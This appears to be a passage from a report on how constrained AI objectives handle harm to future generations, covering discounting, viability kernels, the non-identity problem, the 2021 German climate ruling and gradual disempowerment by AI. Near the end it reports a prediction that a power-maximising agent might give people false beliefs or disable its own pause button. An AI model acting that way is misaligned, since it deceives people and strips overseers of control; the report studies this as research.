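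Chichilnisky and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that humanity is certain to die out eventually. They weight each generation's welfare by its chance of existing and otherwise treat everyone alike. This works if welfare has upper and lower bounds and the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. With an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, that number is finite for a constant population but infinite for one that grows by 0.2% a year forever. They also note that Koopmans was studying how one consumer plans ahead, and that Diamond himself has said such results shouldn't decide whether to discount the welfare of later generations.

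A limit on harm doesn't require a complete ranking of policies, because it only sorts them into allowed and forbidden. The rule "Never poison anyone's well" treats all generations alike, and poisoning a well at any date violates it. The difficulty of ranking policies returns when the agent has to choose among those the limit allows.

### Dictatorship of the present and of the future

Chichilnisky (1996), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, proposes a weaker requirement than equal treatment of generations. Her two axioms require only that neither the present nor the far future alone determines how options are ranked. She argues that, at a discount rate of 5%, preventing the Earth's destruction in 200 years would be worth no more than an apartment. That figure is too low, because a year's world output of $30 trillion, discounted at 5% for 200 years, is still worth about $1.7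 billion, and it would take almost 380 years of discounting to reduce it to the price of an apartment.

A way of ranking futures is a dictatorship of the present if, whenever it ranks one future above another, there is a date after which no change to either can reverse the order. A discounted sum always has this property. Suppose that γ is 0.99, welfare at each step lies between 0 and 1, and one future scores 0.1 more than another. Welfare from step 757 onwards adds less than 0.05 to either future's score. Even if the better future falls to 0 for ever from that step and the worse one rises to 1, the order stays the same.

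A discounted cost limit behaves in the same way. If a policy uses up 0.05 of a limit of 0.1, and no step can cost more than 1, the policy can also cause complete ruin at every step from 757 onwards and still comply. Costs in the distant future can change whether a policy complies only if it is otherwise exactly at the limit, as every harmless policy is when the limit is zero. A finite sum goes further by fixing in advance a date after which all costs are ignored.

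The future dictates a ranking of outcomes if changes to any finite number of early generations can never reverse it. This is true of ranking by long-run average, and a limit on long-run average cost has the same flaw, since it stays satisfied however much harm occurs in the first million steps. A rule to stay in the viability kernel lets neither the present nor the future dictate, because it forbids violations at every date.

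### A mixture of the two

Chichilnisky's solution is to add the two kinds of ranking together. Asheim and Ekeland (2015), in *Resource Conservation across Generations in a Ramsey-Chichilnisky Model*, use a simple version:

(1 − α) × discounted welfare + α × long-run average welfare,

where α is between 0 and 1, and the discounted part is scaled so that steady welfare of 1 scores 1. Chichilnisky proves that every continuous criterion meeting both axioms has this general form, if the trade-off between two generations doesn't depend on how well off they are. It consists of a sum with shrinking weights and a part that depends only on the infinitely distant future. Chichilnisky and colleagues suggest reading α as the chance that humanity never dies out.

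The same formula can measure harm. With α = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, permanent ruin of the pond counts as at least 0.2 no matter when it begins, so a limit of 0.1 forbids it. But if the pond is ruined from year 300 to year 1,000 and then recovers, the total is only about 0.04, all from the discounted part, because the long-run average is zero. The limit allows these 700 years of ruin because they come late and eventually end. Asheim makes the general objection in *Sustainable Intergenerational Preferences* that one axiom protects the present and the other protects the infinite future, but neither protects the generations in between.

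### A limit on the long run

Chichilnisky (2009), in *Avoiding Extinction*, claims that maximising the mixed criterion, discounted welfare plus λ times long-run welfare, is equivalent to maximising discounted welfare alone while keeping long-run welfare at or above a level K. She argues that the two problems have the same solution if λ is the rate at which discounted welfare would rise if K were lowered slightly. For an endangered species, λ is the value of a little more of the species at the point of extinction.

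This replaces a limit with a reward of the right size, as in the convex problems at the start of this report. The proof treats endless time as a finite list of periods whose last entry stands for infinity, then uses the standard method for constrained problems. In general it also relies on the axiom of choice, an assumption that can guarantee something exists without giving a way to find it. Chichilnisky ensures that a best plan exists by requiring a common bound on how much the possible plans rise and fall over time.

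Suppose, for example, that each harvest is worth 0.5, and that the farmer can dredge the pond by giving up ten harvests, after which each harvest is worth 0.53. With γ = 0.99, starting now lowers the discounted total by about 2.1, and every 69 years of delay halves that loss. The long-run average rises by 0.03 no matter when the work starts. Under the mixed criterion, no starting date is best, because waiting another year is always better, but never dredging is worse than dredging late enough.

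Requiring long-run welfare of at least 0.53 leads to the same difficulty. The farmer can meet this requirement with a loss as close to zero as desired, so its multiplier λ is zero. But with λ = 0, the best plan is never to dredge, which breaks the requirement. With finitely many periods, the farmer would have to dredge before the last one, and the loss could not be made arbitrarily small. The bound on rises and falls doesn't help either, because every plan here has the same rises and falls.

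Asheim and Ekeland prove that the mixed criterion has no optimal path in Ramsey's standard growth model, for the same reason. They add that the criterion is inconsistent over time. When the planned date for dredging arrives, a farmer who applies the criterion again has the same reason to postpone dredging as before.

There are several ways to avoid this problem. Chichilnisky shows that, for a renewable resource, an optimum exists if and only if the discount rate falls to zero over time. The best path then approaches the highest level of welfare that can last forever, which she calls the green golden rule. In *Sustainable exploitation of a natural resource*, Figuieres and Tidball (2012) choose only among mixtures of the discounted optimum and a steady programme that leads to the green golden rule.

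Asheim and Ekeland instead treat the generations as players in a game, each applying the mixed criterion. If the resource is scarce and grows quickly, the generations follow the discounted optimum and the long-run term has no effect. If it is plentiful and grows slowly, they may conserve more than they would under discounting alone, because each generation knows that if it takes too much, its successors will run the stock down to a permanently lower level, which the long-run term counts as a loss.

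### An economy with an exhaustible resource

Chichilnisky's mixed criterion gives the same answer as discounting if people's only source of welfare is consuming a fixed stock, such as oil, because the highest consumption that can last for ever is then zero. In 1974 Partha Dasgupta, Geoffrey Heal and Robert Solow studied a more hopeful case, in which machines and other capital can gradually replace the resource.

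Suppose that yearly output is K⁰·⁴ × R⁰·², where K is the stock of capital and R is the amount of the resource used that year. The economy starts with 100 units of capital and 500 of the resource. There is no population growth or technical progress, and capital doesn't wear out. If people use 10 units of the resource at first, output is 10, and they can consume 8 and invest 2. As capital grows by 2 a year, they need less of the resource to keep output at 10, using 2.5 units a year after 50 years and 0.1 after 450. Their total use of the resource over all time is exactly 500 units, so consumption can stay at 8 forever. Solow showed that a constant positive level of consumption is possible in this kind of economy only if the exponent on capital is larger than the one on the resource.

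A society that discounts welfare doesn't choose this path. To keep consumption up, people have to add ever more capital to a dwindling flow of the resource, so the return on capital falls. On the constant path, the return is 4% at the start, 2% after 50 years and 1% after 150. If ρ is 1%, consumption shrinks under Ramsey's formula whenever the return is below 1%. Dasgupta and Heal found that consumption on the discounted optimum may rise at first but eventually falls towards zero. This happens for any constant ρ above zero, even though nobody in the model wants to harm later people and a decent life for everyone is feasible.

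### Maximin and minimal rights

Maximin chooses the path on which the worst-off generation does best. Economists take the idea from the American philosopher John Rawls, although he didn't apply it to saving between generations. In the example, maximin gives everyone a consumption of 8. If the economy starts with 1 unit of capital instead of 100, everyone gets about 2.5. The first generation could save a little more and make all its successors richer, but its own consumption would then fall below 2.5, so maximin rules out the extra saving. Asheim objects that maximin can therefore perpetuate poverty. Adding up welfare without discounting has the opposite fault, because it can require almost unlimited saving for people who will be better off.

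Vincent Martinet, who co-wrote *Risque et durabilité*, uses viability theory to guarantee a list of minimal rights to every generation. The list can include a minimum level of consumption and a part of the natural resource that nobody may use. The starting amounts of capital and the resource determine which combinations of these rights are possible.

| Resource kept for ever | Highest consumption that everyone can have |
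|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 |
| 250 | 6.7 |
| 400 | 5.3 |
| 490 | 3.0 |

Keeping half of the resource lowers the guaranteed consumption by only about a sixth, while keeping nearly all of it lowers it by more than 60%. Martinet proposes choosing the combination of rights that people value most, which extends maximin to more than one good.

The guarantee can't exceed what the present economy can provide for ever, so a poor starting point means a low floor for everyone. A floor still allows people to have more. If the society maximises discounted welfare with a floor of 5, some early generations consume more than 8 and later ones eventually live at the floor. A floor of 8 prevents this but leaves only one path, on which every generation consumes exactly 8.

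Asheim, with Tapan Mitra and Bertil Tungodden, has developed a different criterion. It weighs present welfare against discounted future welfare only when the present generation is worse off than later ones. Otherwise it puts the interests of later generations first. In economies with exhaustible resources, this lets a poor society grow at first but doesn't let a rich one raise its own consumption at the expense of poorer successors.

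## What cost functions and safe sets leave out about the future

Martinet's minimal rights protect every generation, but only for the goods that someone has listed. Cost functions and safe sets also protect only what someone has included, which is why the farmer could plough up the meadow that nobody had listed. A designer has to decide whose losses count before choosing a discount factor or a horizon.

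Nozick's side-constraints apply clearly to living people, who can consent to some acts and accept compensation for others. People born in a hundred years can't do either today, but they can still be protected. If someone poisons a well now and a child drinks from it in a hundred years, the child will have rights by then, and the delay doesn't make the poisoning more acceptable. The harder problem is that the child might never have been born if people had acted differently.

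### Harm to people who would not otherwise exist

The British philosopher Derek Parfit made this problem famous with a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* sets out in detail. A community can conserve its natural resources or deplete them. Depletion makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. The argument that this wrongs nobody has five premises:

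1. Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm, so conceiving a child at a different moment would almost certainly produce a different child.
2. A policy as large as depletion changes whom people meet and when they have children. After two centuries, practically nobody alive would also have been born under conservation.
3. Life after depletion is hard but still worth living.
4. People whose lives are worth living are not worse off than if they had never existed.
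5. A choice is wrong only if it is bad for someone who does or will exist.

The first four premises imply that depletion isn't bad for anyone who lives with its consequences. The fifth then implies that depletion isn't wrong. Most philosophers find this conclusion unbelievable, but they disagree about which premise to give up.

A cost function has the same problem if it compares each person's welfare with what that person would otherwise have had. Suppose 1,000 people will live in the area in two centuries, with a welfare of 80 each under conservation and 50 each under depletion. If the same people would exist under both policies, depletion would lower each person's welfare by 30, or 30,000 in total. But different people would exist under each policy, so nobody loses anything by this measure, and even a cost limit of zero allows depletion.

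David Heyd and David Boonin accept that such choices are not wrong. Boonin suggests that we see low welfare and mistakenly assume that someone has become worse off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, philosophers who understand the distinction still object to depletion. Heyd adds that many of these choices also harm people who would have existed whatever was chosen. For example, someone who buries broken glass in a wood may injure a neighbour's child, who would have been born anyway.

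If a buried drum of pesticide will leak within a few years, the harm it could do to a neighbour's child is a reason not to bury it. The later the leak, the fewer of its victims are people who would have been born whether or not the drum was buried. A measure of harm that compares how each person fares with and without the burial can therefore give less weight to later leaks, even when the designer uses no discount factor.

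### What the replies would measure

Philosophers who think depletion is wrong give different reasons, and each reason would require a different cost function. The table applies three of them to the 1,000 people, assuming that everyone has a right to a welfare of at least 60 and that depletion uses up half the resources.

| Reason depletion is wrong | What the cost function measures | Cost of depletion |
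|---|---|---|
| It violates the rights of whoever is alive later | Number of people below the guaranteed level | 1,000 people |
| It makes the world worse, whoever lives in it | Shortfall in total welfare compared with conservation | 30,000 |
| It breaks a duty to pass on what we inherited | Share of the inherited resources used up | 50% |

Gregory Kavka's example of a slave child shows the appeal of the rights reply. A couple accepts $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child suffers but has a life worth living, and would not have existed without the contract. Still, the couple seems to have wronged the child. If they did so by violating a right, nobody has to compare the child's life with not existing. A designer likewise doesn't need to know who will be born, only how many people will fall below the guaranteed level. But the result depends on where that level is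 set. If it were 40 instead of 60, depletion would violate nobody's rights.

Appealing to a worse world means rejecting the fifth premise. This has the advantage of counting how far people fall short, but a minimum for total welfare also lets a larger population make up for worse lives. 1,000 people with a welfare of 80 each would meet a minimum of 80,000, but so would 80,000 people with a welfare of 1 each. Parfit called it "repugnant" to hold that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of excellent ones.

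Using average welfare avoids this result but counts the birth of a very happy child as a loss if everyone else is even happier. Another method subtracts a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding up the total. If that amount is 20, then 100 extra people with a welfare of 10 lower the total by 1,000, while one extra person in agony, with a welfare of −500, lowers it by only 520. The method therefore ranks adding the person in agony above adding the 100 others, which Gustaf Arrhenius named the sadistic conclusion.

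The American legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss argued in 1989 that each generation holds the Earth in trust and has a duty to pass on the variety and quality of its resources, and access to them. A generation can fail in this duty even if no one knows who the beneficiaries will be. But the duty requires an inventory of the inheritance as it stood on some date, and the choice of date matters. If each generation has to pass on only what it received, then after one generation half ruins the pond, its successors are allowed to leave it half ruined for ever.

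### Value that belongs to nobody

Rights, total welfare and trusts all concern people, since a trust exists for its beneficiaries. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley described a case with no people left to protect. The last person alive after the collapse of the world system destroys every animal and plant he can, perhaps painlessly. Routley used the case to challenge a principle he found throughout Western ethics, that people may do as they wish if they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves. The last man seems to follow this principle, but Routley thought he acted wrongly.

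Lamb (2018) argues in *The Last Man* that if the last man acts wrongly, the principle is inadequate and we need environmental grounds for judging acts. But the case doesn't establish what those grounds are or that trees have rights. Lamb also finds no explicit claim in the 1973 paper that living things are valuable in themselves. According to Freya Mathews, the position Routley later developed with Val Routley does rest on such intrinsic value.

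The case won't persuade anyone who doesn't share Routley's judgement. In 1903 G. E. Moore asked readers to imagine two worlds that no one could ever see, one beautiful and one a heap of filth, and concluded that it was better for the beautiful one to exist. By 1912 he doubted that anything could be good in itself without some feeling or consciousness. On that later view, the last man may still do wrong by killing animals that can feel, but a forest without such animals has no value in itself.

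Routley tentatively suggested a wider rule, which would also forbid acts that would harm people if there were any in the environment. A designer could apply it by assigning a cost to every state that would harm an imaginary visitor. Poisoning the pond would then have a cost even if nobody ever came. Losing an orchid would have a cost only if the imagined visitor cares about orchids. Routley thought the suggestion "none too adequate".

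H. J. McCloskey distinguished a duty to someone from a duty concerning something. On this distinction, we may have a duty to preserve a great painting without owing the painting anything. A constrained MDP can likewise assign a cost of 1 to losing the last orchid without specifying who is harmed. But somebody has to think of including the orchid, and then justify that cost to people who would rather use the land for a car park.

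Economists treat forests, fish stocks and clean water as natural capital, which provides services as machines do. This gives people a reason to include parts of nature in a cost function or safe set. Some natural capital, such as the ozone layer, has no adequate substitute. Suppose a farm is worth 300, including 100 for its pond, and the farmer can drain the pond and buy machinery that raises the total to 320. A rule that total wealth must not fall allows this, while a separate minimum for the pond forbids it. But the pond counts as capital because people use it, and after the last man dies it provides no services to anyone. Natural capital can therefore account for things that have no substitute, but only if someone uses them.

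### Good things that never happen

A constraint on harm usually doesn't count the failure to create something valuable. If the farmer never plants an orchard that would have fed the village for centuries, nobody loses anything they had, so the cost function assigns zero. The same reasoning applies to people. Suppose a village of 1,000 has one unavoidable serious accident a year, and the constraint allows a long-run average of half an accident a year. The village breaks this limit if it continues forever, but meets it if everyone decides to have no children, because there are no more accidents after the last death.

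Jan Narveson would see no loss in the missing generations themselves, because he held that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Someone who measures total welfare would see an enormous loss, and could count it by redefining cost as the shortfall from the best possible future. But a limit of d on that cost would require everyone to come within d of the best, which is close to an instruction to maximise. A farmer who did nothing would violate it. A more modest requirement, like the fishers' minimum catch, can demand some particular good without demanding as much good as possible.

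### The German climate decision of 2021

The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* is a real example of a limit on using up later people's options. A 2019 law required emissions to fall to 55% below their 1990 level by 2030 and set annual amounts up to that year. An advisory council had estimated that Germany could emit another 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, consistent with a two-in-three chance of limiting warming to 1.75 °C. The law would let the country emit almost all of that by 2030, leaving barely a year's worth at the emission levels expected for 2031.

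The judges reasoned that the constitution requires Germany to become climate neutral eventually, and that nobody knows how to remove carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale. Every tonne allowed now therefore means tighter restrictions later on how people travel, work and live. Those restrictions would be milder if people had time to develop alternatives. By allowing such high emissions before 2030 without planning for the years after, the law already endangered the future freedom of people alive today. The judges held that one generation may not use up most of the carbon budget while making few cuts itself if this leaves the next generation to make drastic ones.

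The farm's slow inflow of phosphorus posed the same problem, but the judges didn't turn the 6.7 billion tonnes into a strict limit. They took the estimate seriously but considered it too uncertain for that purpose.

The order gave parliament until the end of 2022 to set out how reductions would continue after 2030. Parliament had to decide the amounts, or at least the main criteria for them, and couldn't leave this to the government. The court didn't require a stricter target for 2030 or a complete path to 2050, and it warned that fixing a path too early could waste opportunities. It also didn't give climate protection absolute priority over other interests, although climate protection carries more weight as warming gets worse. The Ecologic Institute (2021) points out that the court was not assessing German climate policy in general. Parliament did more than the order required. In the same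 year as the order, it raised the 2030 target to 65% and brought climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045.

The successful complainants, some of them children, were defending their own future freedom. A commentary on the legal website Verfassungsblog calls this the right to intertemporal freedom, a bundle of rights against the effects of the state's present inaction on later freedoms. Because the complainants were already alive, the court didn't have to solve the non-identity problem. It said that the state has a duty to protect future generations, but that people not yet born hold no fundamental rights, so nobody can bring a complaint on their behalf.

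The complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal couldn't rely on the argument about later freedom, because they will never be subject to Germany's future restrictions. The court also rejected their claim that Germany had failed to protect them from climate change, and it held that two environmental associations had no standing to act as "advocates of nature".

### The same options in different hands

The German decision protects the freedom to choose, but a count of available options can stay the same while people's lives get much worse. Suppose a sluice controls whether a village pond is clear or green. Whoever holds the key can change the pond within a year, and can hand the key to someone else. There are four states, because the pond is clear or green and either the village or a company has the key. Each state is reachable from every other, so relative reachability without discounting records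 no loss in any of these futures:

| Who holds the key | What the holder wants | Years of clear water in the next 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The village | Clear water | 100 |
| The company | Green water, to harvest algae | 0 |
| The village, which has grown used to algae | Green water | 0 |
| The company for 50 years, then the village | Green water, then clear | 50 |

If the company has the key, the village can have clear water only if the company hands the key over, which it doesn't want to do. Clear water still counts as reachable. If the villagers have grown used to algae, they have both the power and the pond they want, and people will disagree about whether anything is missing. The first and last futures end in the same state, but in the last one a generation grew up beside green water. A constraint on only the final state and the options from there can't account for those 50 years.

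The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), uses "value lock-in" for an event that makes one set of values last for an extremely long time. He worries that advanced AI could make this possible, since software doesn't age and rulers could copy it exactly. Many past rulers who meant to fix their values for ever failed within decades, but they relied on officials, soldiers and heirs who died or changed their minds. A ruler with loyal machines might not need to rely on such people.

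A rule that kept values reversible to prevent entrenchment would require societies to remain able to return to every view they had abandoned, including the view that people may own slaves. A permanent ban on slavery also entrenches a value, although few people would object. A designer who wants to prevent entrenchment therefore has to choose which values should remain open to change, and that choice reflects the designer's own values.

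### Losing control a little at a time

Some researchers think people could lose power over their future without anyone seizing it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, contrasts a decisive AI catastrophe, which is a single overwhelming event, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative kind, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption add up until society can no longer absorb a shock. These harms build up slowly, like the phosphorus in the mud, but they also make one another worse.

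In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how this could happen even if AI systems never coordinate to seize power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge will lose to firms that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making the process harder to stop.

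A cost function based on living standards could miss a decline in people's economic influence. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 10,000 while people's total income grows from 60 to 120. Their income has doubled, so the cost is zero, but their share of the economy has fallen from 60% to 1.2%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. By the time poverty exceeds a set limit, people may have too little influence left to correct the problem.

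Limits on individual AI systems could also miss gradual loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that it doesn't come from a single agent causing a single defining event. If 500 firms are each allowed to hand over 0.2% of an industry's decisions to AI, they can all comply while people lose control of the whole industry.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, they describe societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas people in real societies notice changes, argue about them and organise against them. New technology may make a change possible, but people decide whether to make it. He expects conflict, reversals and differences between countries,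 perhaps before the most advanced AI arrives, because people will react to what they expect as well as to what happens.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that economic pressure would weaken the governments and cultural attitudes people might use to resist. They also point out that even the worst regimes of the past depended on human labour, which is the main weakness in an appeal to history. Strikes worked because employers needed the strikers, so past resistance is poor evidence about a world in which employers don't need workers. But Jedlička's objection still applies to the period before then, when people would have both warning and bargaining power. Neither side can estimate from past cases how long that period would last.

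### Protecting people's power

One possible remedy is to measure people's power directly. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI agent that tries to increase people's ability to reach a wide range of goals, without guessing which goals they have. (Jobst Heitzig also co-wrote the work on shelters, glades and lakes.) For each possible goal g, let V(g) be the probability that a person would reach it if they tried, given their limited knowledge and what others are likely to do. In the version that Heitzig and Potham tested, the person's power in bits is

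W = log₂ X, where X is the sum of V(g)² over all goals.

Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has X = 2 and one bit of power. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different possible results, has X = 4 × ¼ = 1 and zero bits. The second score is lower because squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable outcomes. The measure also works better than reachability in the sluice key example. When the company holds the key and wants green water, the clear state is still reachable, but a villager's chance of getting clear water is zero.

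The agent combines people's power by adding up 1/X for everyone, and it tries to keep the sum low. Two people with two options each have a sum of 1. If one of them is left with a single option, that person alone contributes 1, so no gain for the other person can make up for the loss. This protects each person's last real choice, somewhat as a right would.

Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid with one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched a key, opened the door and moved out of the way, although it didn't know where the person wanted to go. But their analysis also predicts that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them reach more goals, and might disable its own pause button if it considered itself very useful to them.

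Their method is an objective rather than a constraint, so it can trade a loss of power at one time for a gain at another. It also discounts the future. With their factor of 0.99, a goal that takes 100 steps to reach has a V of about 0.37 even if success is certain, and squaring reduces that to 0.14. A designer could instead require that nobody's X ever falls below 2, which would give a loss of power in the distant future the same weight as one today. Goals that take several lifetimes would still have little weight unless the designer also changed the discounting inside V.

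Heitzig and Potham leave open who counts as human and how to deal with a changing population. Their formula suits a fixed group. If a designer applied it to whoever is alive at each step, every birth would add 1/X to the sum and count as a loss, so an empty world would have the best possible score. The minimum of 2 has a milder form of the same fault, because an empty world satisfies it. The measure also does not distinguish villagers who want clear water from villagers who have come to prefer algae, since it ignores what people want.

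### Several safe sets, and who may change them

Designers who disagree about what to protect could each draw up a safe set and require the agent to stay in all of them. A biologist might list the orchid that an engineer forgot. But the agent may be able to stay in each set forever without being able to stay in all of them at once. Suppose the pond's water level always rises or falls by one mark a year. Anglers accept levels 1 and 2, and birdwatchers accept levels 2 and 3. Alternating between its two levels would satisfy either group forever. But the only level that both accept is 2, which the pond has to leave the next year, so the joint viability kernel is empty. Adding safe sets makes it less likely that every designer overlooks the same thing, but it also makes it more likely that somebody has to give way, and people not yet born can't contribute a set.

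Regular revision would let future people change the constraint once they exist. The German court favoured this approach when it asked for a path that parliament extends in stages, early enough for people to plan. But a revision can only protect what is still there. If the farmer can ruin the pond in five years, a review every ten years may come too late. At least until the first review, the constraint therefore also has to protect some things whose value is uncertain.

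Small concessions can also add up. If each review loosens a limit by 5%, ten reviews raise it by 63%. A rule that reviews may only tighten the limit prevents this, but then a limit mistakenly set too strict can never be corrected. A compromise is to let an ordinary majority tighten the limit and require a larger majority, or two votes several years apart, to loosen it.

Neither the agent under the constraint nor a company that profits from a looser limit should be able to make the revision. Formal voting rules may not be enough to ensure this. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, companies that rely on AI could shape voters' opinions. The constraint would then have to protect voters' independence as well as the pond.

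Some countries have appointed officials to represent later generations. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. The commissioner can review public bodies and make recommendations but can't overrule them. Israel's parliament appointed a similar commissioner in 2001 and let the post lapse after one five-year term.
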